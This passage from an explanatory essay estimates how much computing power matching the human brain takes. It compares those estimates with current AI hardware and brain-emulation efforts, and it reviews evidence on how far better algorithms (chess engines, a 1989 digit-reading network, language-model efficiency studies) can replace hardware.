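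He does not try to find the smallest amount of computing that would be enough. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know of is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. Studying the brain can likewise show that some number of FLOP/s is enough, given the right program, but not that a machine needs that many.

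Carlsmith considers four methods:

- Mechanisms: estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do.
- Functions: find a program that does the same job as one part of the brain, and scale up.
- Energy limits: use physics to work out how much computing the brain's energy supply could possibly support.
- Communication: compare how fast brains and computers move information around, and infer how much computing the brain does.

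### Counting signals between neurons

The first method gets most of his attention. What happens inside a neuron affects a person's abilities only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model therefore has to reproduce those signals, and can leave out much of the cell's chemistry. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse to its synapses, and each one raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. The calculation has three steps:

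1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive at synapses every second.
3. Each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The firing rate is lower than in most earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100 pulses a second. But Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of only 1.8 pulses a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. And recordings may exaggerate the rate because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

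The low figure of one FLOP per signal covers only adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 leaves room for complications. For example, a signal's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allowed 40 FLOP for modeling that.

The model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived, which is at least a thousand times more often than the neuron fires. These two factors roughly cancel out. A simplified neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s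 for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary.

Learning adds to the computation needed because it changes the strengths of the synapses. He allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which leaves the overall range about the same. Many of these changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that receive signals appear or disappear over two weeks. In artificial neural networks, the usual learning method only about doubles the computation needed to run the network. But nobody knows what method the brain uses, and he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate.

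### Three other methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarises estimates from the other methods. One of them scales up from the retina. Neural networks now predict the retina's output better than simple edge detectors do, and these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether we compare weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

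Image recognition gives lower figures:

1. An efficient program called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. A person can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up takes 10^10 FLOP/s.
2. Suppose the program would need 100 times as much computing to be as good as a person. That makes 10^12 FLOP/s.
3. Suppose that this task takes up 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain then needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

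Carlsmith calls the numbers in steps 2 and 3 "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The visual cortex also does much more than classify pictures.

The third method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases several bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21 FLOP/s. A computer might need more than this to match the brain, because the brain doesn't have to erase bits the way computer chips do, and complicated computations can in theory be done while erasing very few. Several of the experts were nevertheless confident that the true requirement is far below the limit.

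For the fourth method, the research group AI Impacts treated each signal at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, a quantity that engineers also measure in supercomputers. Supercomputers do 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, and if brains have the same ratio, a brain does 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, instead compared a brain with a single graphics processor from 2017 and found that the processor moved information at least as well, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate, and since they differ by a factor of at least 100, this method doesn't narrow the range.

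He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Within the range from the first method, he finds the reasons for lower figures stronger than the reasons for higher ones. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each of them may be wasteful. Evolution was also limited to living cells and to modifying existing designs. Counting components can also overstate what a system does. When Moravec counted the parts of a computer instead of its instructions, the brain's advantage over it shrank from a factor of millions to 40.

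The estimate of 10^15 is for the computing needed to run a system, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". It doesn't include the computing and data needed to train the system, and it doesn't show how to find the right program, so McCarthy could have accepted every number in the report.

### Does it take a deep network to imitate one neuron?

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry every signal to the cell body, which adds the signals up. Real dendrites can combine signals on the way and produce pulses of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced pulses five to ten times as often as the cell bodies did.

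David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how complicated a neuron is, in work released in 2019 and published in 2021. They gave random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of large neuron from the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and the millisecond at which it would fire. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith estimates that this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons needed one, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate for the brain.

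Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make a signal's effect depend on what else is happening in the same branch. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

There are good reasons to think this estimate is too high. The seven-layer network was the smallest the researchers found, but they expected smaller ones to work. Others have since imitated the same model neuron with a network of fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers. If such a network uses each number about once per millisecond, the whole brain would need roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier estimate. The networks also had to predict the neuron's voltage and timing very precisely, and the brain may not depend on that much precision.

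More fundamentally, predicting a system can take more computing than the system itself does. Meteorologists use a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though the hurricane could not be used as one. To get round this objection, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron a task that a deep network can do, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Success would be very strong evidence that neurons are powerful computers, but Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

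Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and was then advising Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much they can compute. Branches join on the way to the cell body, so each one can only combine the signals that reach it. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each more complicated operation takes 10. A neuron that simply adds its inputs and then decides whether to fire needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and perform their own operation, they need 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOP. Adding the ten results and deciding whether to fire takes another 20, so the neuron can do more interesting things with only 11% more computing. Even a separate operation for every input would increase the total only about twelvefold.

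This argument works only if the model processes every input at every step. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 is based only on signals that arrive, and a neuron with 1,000 inputs might receive just one signal per millisecond. If the model also had to update 100 branches every millisecond, those updates would take hundreds of times as much computation as the signal. Carlsmith admits that this could raise the total by a factor of 100 or more, unless the model can skip branches where nothing is happening. He regards dendrites as the largest source of uncertainty about what makes neurons fire.

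### Chemical signals and other complications

Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. These chemicals matter because they can change how whole groups of neurons respond. But they are slow, they mostly affect many cells at once, and a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet. A model needs much less computing to represent a change that affects thousands of neurons for several seconds than to represent those neurons' individual signals.

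Glia, the brain's supporting cells, may process information too. In zebrafish, some glia track whether the fish's efforts to move are working, and make it give up when they aren't. The human brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each took as much computing to model as a neuron does, the total would only double. One study estimates that a glial cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if glia did most of the brain's computing.

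A greater difficulty is that some neurons have electrical connections that work continuously. A model might have to update these every millisecond, about a thousand times as often as an ordinary synapse receives a signal. They would then account for most of the operations unless they were at least a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to think they play a minor role, which is weaker evidence than a count of these connections would be.

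He noticed that experts' answers depended partly on where they placed the burden of proof. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary, while others start with everything known about cells and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. At a 2007 workshop on copying brains in software, most participants chose a level of detail that would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, though people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of experts.

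Current methods may not be able to settle the question. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They could record and alter every part of it and found interesting patterns, but these didn't explain how the chip processes information. Neuroscientists have much less access to a brain and no design documents to check their conclusions against.

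### Comparing estimates with hardware

Newer estimates haven't reduced the uncertainty. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with a central value of 10^16, but takes these numbers from earlier literature. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate 6.24 × 10^18. They assume that the brain consists of "neural spheres", groups of neurons arranged to use as little energy as possible, which store information in repeating patterns of activity. They base this on simulations of small groups, some with only five or ten neurons.

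One reason to doubt Ma and Guo's figure is that it would make the brain up to 79% as efficient as Landauer's principle allows, though they find this reassuring. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use between 100,000 and 100 million times the minimum energy.

How computers compare with brains depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. Nvidia rates its H100 chip, launched in 2022 for AI work, at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

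| Estimate for one brain | FLOP/s | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Signals at synapses, low end | 10^13 | a hundredth of one |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^15 | 1 |
| Signals at synapses, high end | 10^17 | 100 |
| Ma and Guo | 6 × 10^18 | 6,000 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 2 million |

The largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A cluster of 200,000 H100s can do up to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for every estimate in the table except the last. Newer chips are faster. Sharma gives about 5 × 10^16 operations per second for Nvidia's 2026 model, though only with 4-bit numbers and when the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. That precision may be enough, because one study found that synapse strengths carry about 4.7 bits of information.

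Sharma also estimates that all the AI hardware in the world's data centres could do between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 2024. At 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, that equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. If every neuron needed a seven-layer network, the same hardware would equal between one and five brains.

So the argument's missing premise, that machines have enough processing power, was doubtful in 1976 but is probably true today. The computer that Moravec used did less than a million instructions per second, far below the lowest estimate here. A large cluster now has enough FLOP/s unless the very highest estimates are right. But FLOP/s ratings are peak speeds, and a computer with enough FLOP/s can still be unable to run the program.

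### Why FLOP/s are not enough

A computer that modelled every synapse would have to store at least the strength of each one. At one byte each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the synapses would take 1,250 to 12,500 of them, even if a single chip could do all the arithmetic. Recording which neurons each synapse connects would take several more bytes per synapse. When Izhikevich ran a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program had to work out the simulated brain's wiring again at every step.

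The chip also has to fetch these numbers from memory. By Sharma's figures, a chip of Nvidia's 2024 generation can do about 4 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s but read only 8 × 10^12 bytes a second. To run at full speed, it has to do about 500 operations with every byte it reads. A program that fetches a one-byte synapse strength and adds it to a voltage does one operation per byte, so the chip would be idle more than 99% of the time. It could handle at most 8 trillion signals a second, slightly fewer than the lowest estimate for the brain. AI programs partly avoid this limit by using each stored number on many inputs at once. A brain doesn't have to fetch synapse strengths, because each synapse stores its own and applies it on the spot.

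Connections between chips cause similar delays. A neuron sends signals to thousands of others, and in a large model many of those neurons will be on other chips. If the model advances in one-millisecond steps, the signals from one step have to arrive before the next can begin. Moravec ran into this problem with his Connection Machine in 1992.

### Copying a brain

A program could match a person's abilities without working anything like a brain. Some researchers want to copy the brain's workings instead, so that they wouldn't need to invent the program. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls such a copy an emulation if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and a simulation if it only gives the same outputs.

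They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would contain the memory itself, or would report that there wasn't one. (Most researchers call any large model of neurons a simulation.)

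To emulate a brain, researchers would first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They would then preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the neurons from slice to slice. People still have to correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, researchers would build a model with the same connections, adjust it until its activity matched the recordings, and test it in a real or simulated body.

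| Animal | Neurons | Progress so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Connectome since 1986; models reproduce specific behaviours | How each neuron responds when others are stimulated |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Several adult connectomes; models reproduce the activity of known circuits | Recordings and molecular detail from the same animals |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Recordings from about a million neurons of the cortex at once | A whole connectome; more memory and faster links between chips |
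| Human | 86 billion | Simplified models of about the right size | Nearly all the necessary data |

The worm is a good test of whether processing power is the obstacle. Any laptop can run a model of its 302 neurons, and researchers have had the wiring diagram for decades, but in 2020 nobody had a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. An expert with years of experience on the problem told Carlsmith that existing models captured less than half of the worm's behaviour. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or which chemicals affect it.

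A simulation of the fly's nervous system now fits on a single graphics processor, so fly researchers also lack data rather than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers very rarely have both recordings and a connectome from the same individual. Even with both, many different model settings may fit the recordings equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate particular neurons and see what changes.

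Hardware becomes a problem when emulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors as the main limits, ahead of processing power. Mapping the brain is also expensive. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The true cost at today's prices would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

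### The largest simulations

Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain by filling gaps in the data with averages and guesses. In 2013 a team used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.7 billion neurons joined by 10.4 trillion synapses. The computer took 40 minutes to calculate one second of activity, so the model ran 2,400 times slower than a brain.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai published a much larger simulation in 2024, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It has as many neurons as a human brain but at most about half as many synapses, and it ran roughly a hundred times slower than real time. Simulating a human brain with neurons as simple as this model's takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, far less than that many processors can perform, so the delay probably came mainly from storing and exchanging signals.

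In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku. Their model has only about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it divides each neuron into many parts, so it can represent what happens along the dendrites. Fugaku took about half a minute to calculate one second of activity.

None of these models thinks. Their builders don't know the strengths of individual synapses, so they choose connections that fit overall statistics, such as how densely two regions are linked. A person's knowledge and skills presumably depend on the details those statistics leave out. Similarly, a language model with its learned numbers replaced by random ones would perform just as many FLOP/s but produce gibberish. Most large simulations also leave out the chemical signals that adjust groups of neurons, have no body, and cover only short periods,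 which gives them little opportunity to learn.

The Fudan model is clearer evidence than whales are that processing power alone is not enough. Whales may understand more than anyone has been able to test, but nobody suspects that the model has hidden understanding. However, the model is not evidence that a well-organised program could manage with less power, because its builders were trying to match the brain's size.

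Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete data on the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fly, and then finding out which biological details a model needs to behave like the animal. The same experiments would help with the disagreement about FLOP/s. If a simulated fly with simple model neurons behaved like a real fly, that would be good evidence for the lower estimates. If the simulation had to include every dendrite and chemical signal to behave correctly, the figure of 10^15 for the human brain would look much too low.

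## Old computers running new programs: how much can better algorithms replace hardware?

The Fudan model has as many neurons as a human brain but can't think. McCarthy's claim concerns the opposite case, a modest machine with an excellent program. He held that the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough if someone had known how to program them. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody has the program. But for narrower tasks such as chess, we now have far better programs than in the 1990s, and researchers have worked out what these programs could have done on the hardware of the time.

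### Chess on a desktop computer from 1994

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 chips built for chess. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an experiment Michael Hippke published in August 2020, tested how much of this hardware a better program would have made unnecessary. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the programs aren't good enough.

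Hippke measured playing strength by Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850. The experiment had three steps:

1. Take Stockfish 8, a strong modern program that searches through possible moves, and have it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs.
2. Slow it down by limiting the number of positions it can examine.
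3. Use speed tests of chess programs on old computers to convert each limit into MIPS, and then into the year when ordinary computers became that fast.

At the speed of a 2019 computer, about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz Intel 486, which went on sale in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. So with the right program, a desktop computer could have played as well as the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him. Hippke estimates that better algorithms improved chess on ordinary computers as much as 100 to 1,000 times more processing power would have, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

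He didn't run Stockfish on a real 486. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, he says his test used a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had. But memory makes little difference to Stockfish's rating. His conversion to MIPS could also be off by as much as 50%, but computers were improving so fast that this would move the date by only about a year.

The result also undermines Moravec's argument from chess, which assumed that Kasparov used about a thirtieth of his brain to play as well as Deep Blue. If 68 MIPS is enough to play like Kasparov, the same reasoning lowers the estimate for the whole brain from 100 million MIPS to about 2,000 MIPS. That is surely far too low, but it shows that such an estimate depends heavily on how good the program is.

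But better algorithms can make up for only so much missing hardware. Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on the even slower computers of the 1980s, which can examine too few positions for a clever search to help much. In a similar test of another program, Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 rating points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added about 80. Hippke suspects that future programs will gain little more on a machine as slow as a 486, but his experiment shows only what one program could do there, and a better one might do more.

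A year later, Hippke tried the reverse, an old program on new hardware, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He first tested Rebel 6, from a family of programs that were among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he couldn't measure the difference. He then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors had become about eight times faster. An eightfold increase in speed closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list, so Hippke credits better algorithms with the other 50% to 70%. He tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

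*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) made a similar comparison using a real old computer. The task was to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, which engineers do when they check chip designs. Programs from 2016 to 2019 ran on a Pentium III from 1999, and programs from 1996 to 2003 ran on a computer from 2019, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

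Chess and logic may be unusually favourable cases, because people have worked on them for decades and can easily tell whether a new program is better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with about a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, but many had barely improved.

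### Modern methods on a network from 1989

Stockfish doesn't learn while it plays, so these tests don't measure the computation needed for learning. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reran an experiment that does. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had about 1,000 artificial neurons and 9,760 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster.

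The original images are lost, so he made similar ones by shrinking images from a later collection. He then introduced modern methods one after another, keeping each earlier change:

| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| Newer way of scoring errors during training | 87 |
| Newer way of adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| Training images shifted slightly at random | 43 |
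| Some neurons switched off at random during training ("dropout"), and a simpler type of neuron | 32 |
| 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 | 24 |

Modern methods alone cut the mistakes by about 60%, from 82 to 32. The network stayed the same size and would have read digits just as quickly on a computer from 1989. Training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three, which would still have been practical. McCarthy was right to this extent, because the workstation could have made far fewer mistakes if its users had known these methods.

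After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Many later inventions help only in much larger networks, mostly by keeping their training stable. Training on more images helped, but it took more computing. When he trained the unimproved network on 50,000 images, he went through them 100 times, for a total of 5 million presentations instead of the original 168,000. This would have taken the 1989 workstation about 90 days. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer.

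The task was also easy, since even the original network read 95% of the digits correctly. The rerun therefore shows how much a working network can gain from better methods, but not that those methods could have given the same workstation an ability that seemed far beyond it, such as answering questions in English.

### Estimating progress in language models

Researchers usually define algorithmic efficiency for language models by training compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, it is twice as efficient. The simplest way to estimate progress is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them.

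Estimates of how much algorithms have improved depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. The compute needed to recognise images as well as AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target makes the new algorithms look less important, because older methods can reach it with a little more compute. Older methods might need an enormous amount to reach a harder target, so the new algorithms would then seem to explain nearly all the progress.

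Ho and colleagues instead fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form it is:

prediction error = A / (N × e^(a × years))^α + B / (D × e^(b × years))^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of text used to train it. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the error falls as the model or the amount of training text grows. The rates a and b describe how much more a developer gets out of each parameter and each word every year as methods improve. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so if better methods halve both the parameters and the text that a model needs, they cut the compute to a quarter.

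Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly threefold per year, though the true halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months. Over 2014 to 2023, that trend gives a 22,000-fold improvement. The compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so added compute contributed more than better algorithms did.

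Other estimates are higher:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training on text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly initial training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same, by direct comparison of models | Mostly initial training | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

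*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls its own direct comparison "quite unreliable" because so few models are suitable. Comparing only two models can be misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a monthly rate would imply that efficiency improves about 244 million-fold (5^12) per year.

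The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper draws a separate line for each level of performance. The median line gives 16-fold progress per year, while an average weighted by the researcher's judgement gives 60-fold. The researcher expects 20-fold progress in the following year, and the range in the table is for that figure.

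Matching a model's performance may be easier than reaching that level first, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore warns that part of the measured gain depends on models that needed far more compute.

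Its best guess is still about 10-fold progress per year, with a range of 2 to 50. It takes the rough agreement between different methods as some evidence of fast progress. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that similar-looking yearly rates can measure different things, in which case their agreement means little. Most of the estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, improvements that came from compute can be wrongly attributed to algorithms, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the growth rate found by Ho and colleagues could be up to nine times too high.

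### Gains that depend on scale

If a 22,000-fold improvement applied to old computers, one machine from 2014 using the methods of 2023 could do what would have taken 22,000 such machines using the methods of 2014. Ho and colleagues warned against this conclusion because they had not observed such a large gain anywhere in their data, and because older designs can be more efficient than newer ones at small scales.

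In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Overall, the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training text, raised the total to about 76 times.

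To find out where the rest of the 22,000 came from, they trained models of different sizes. The important change was from LSTMs to transformers, a design from 2017 that compares the words in a passage with one another directly. The transformer's advantage grew as training compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

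A new design's advantage over an old one grows with compute if its error falls faster as compute increases. Suppose the error is proportional to C^−0.08 for the old design and C^−0.1 for the new one, where C is the training compute. To match an old model trained with C, the new design needs only C^0.8, which is less by a factor of C^0.2. If developers use a million times more compute, that factor becomes about 16 times larger (10^(6 × 0.2) ≈ 16) without any new invention.

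Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers is worth a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text is worth 3.7, and everything else together is worth about 2.6. Together these multiply to roughly 3,360. The first two improvements, which depend on the amount of compute, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement hardware makes in ten years if it doubles every two.

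A mid-1990s desktop that did about 10 million FLOP/s would have needed more than 30 years to perform even 10^16 FLOP. So even an owner who fully understood modern language-model algorithms could not have gotten most of the gain from them on that machine.

The exact factors are much less certain than the pattern. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would greatly change the result. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as much as they have tuned transformers.

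But in two other experiments, methods that work very well on large computers also did less well on small ones. Karpathy tried a tiny transformer on the digits and couldn't make it match the older type of network. In Hippke's tests, the neural-network chess program Leela needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on 1990s hardware, although such programs can beat Stockfish 8 on modern machines.

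Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models that all use the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. So a high yearly rate may come from developers using more compute with an algorithm that makes good use of it, rather than from anyone discovering better algorithms.

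Better training text also accounts for some of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined public methods for building models from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They trained small models with these combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, while replacing the method helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

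Newer collections of training text draw on far more of the internet, and their makers filter it more carefully, sometimes with a program trained to predict which pages will help. Most estimates count better data as "algorithmic progress", though it is neither a faster computer nor a better learning method. Patel and Han think careful filtering may help large models less, since these have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. They also think their measurements understate the value of the newer methods, which mainly let developers train much larger models without training breaking down.

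### Running a program, training it and discovering it

McCarthy's claim is most plausible if it is only about running a finished program. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, Intel's ASCI Red, did about 10^12 FLOP/s. Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and needs about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 16 billion FLOP, to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). ASCI Red could in theory have produced about 60 tokens a second, faster than most people read. But Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken ASCI Red about 23,000 years.

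The finished parameters would have worked in 1997, but nobody then could have produced them with Meta's methods. McCarthy could answer that a method thousands of times more efficient may exist. The experiments don't rule this out. They show only that the methods we have found for language don't provide that efficiency on small machines.

Discovering better algorithms takes still more computing, because researchers have to try many ideas that fail. Stockfish's developers test a proposed change by having two versions play thousands of games against each other on volunteers' computers. A 486 could have run the resulting program, but by Hippke's figures it would have needed about four years to do the testing that a 2019 computer does in a day. Karpathy could try a change to the digit network in a few minutes, whereas LeCun's group would have waited at least three days for each result.

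Large computers may also be necessary to recognise a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that depends on scale can look unimportant in a small test, and that some algorithms might even make small models worse while making large ones better. According to Epoch AI, training models to reason at length before they answer would probably have done little for the small models of 2019, so researchers who tried it then might well have given up on it. Conversely, many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Today's AI laboratories face the same problem at a much larger scale, since they need computing power for experiments as well as for the models they release.

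This supports Moravec's view that slow computers delay the discovery of good programs, but slow computers don't explain every delay. Shifting the digits a little and switching off neurons at random (dropout) are simple ideas, and LeCun's group could have tested both on their workstation in less than two weeks. Yet dropout became known only in 2012. For more than twenty years before that, researchers had computers fast enough to show that it worked but lacked the idea.

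## Language models compared with a human lifetime of learning

Language models are the best test so far of Moravec's view that processing power comes first. Nobody wrote the rules they use to translate a letter or repair a program. Developers used computing power to train them instead, and Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. One image-recognition program needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, and its training took a billion times as much.

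### A lifetime in FLOP

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, would do about 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. His wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates how much computing went into training particular models. It uses the number of parameters and the amount of training text if the developer has published them, and otherwise relies on clues such as cost.

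| Model | Year | Training compute | Human lifetimes, at 10^24 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
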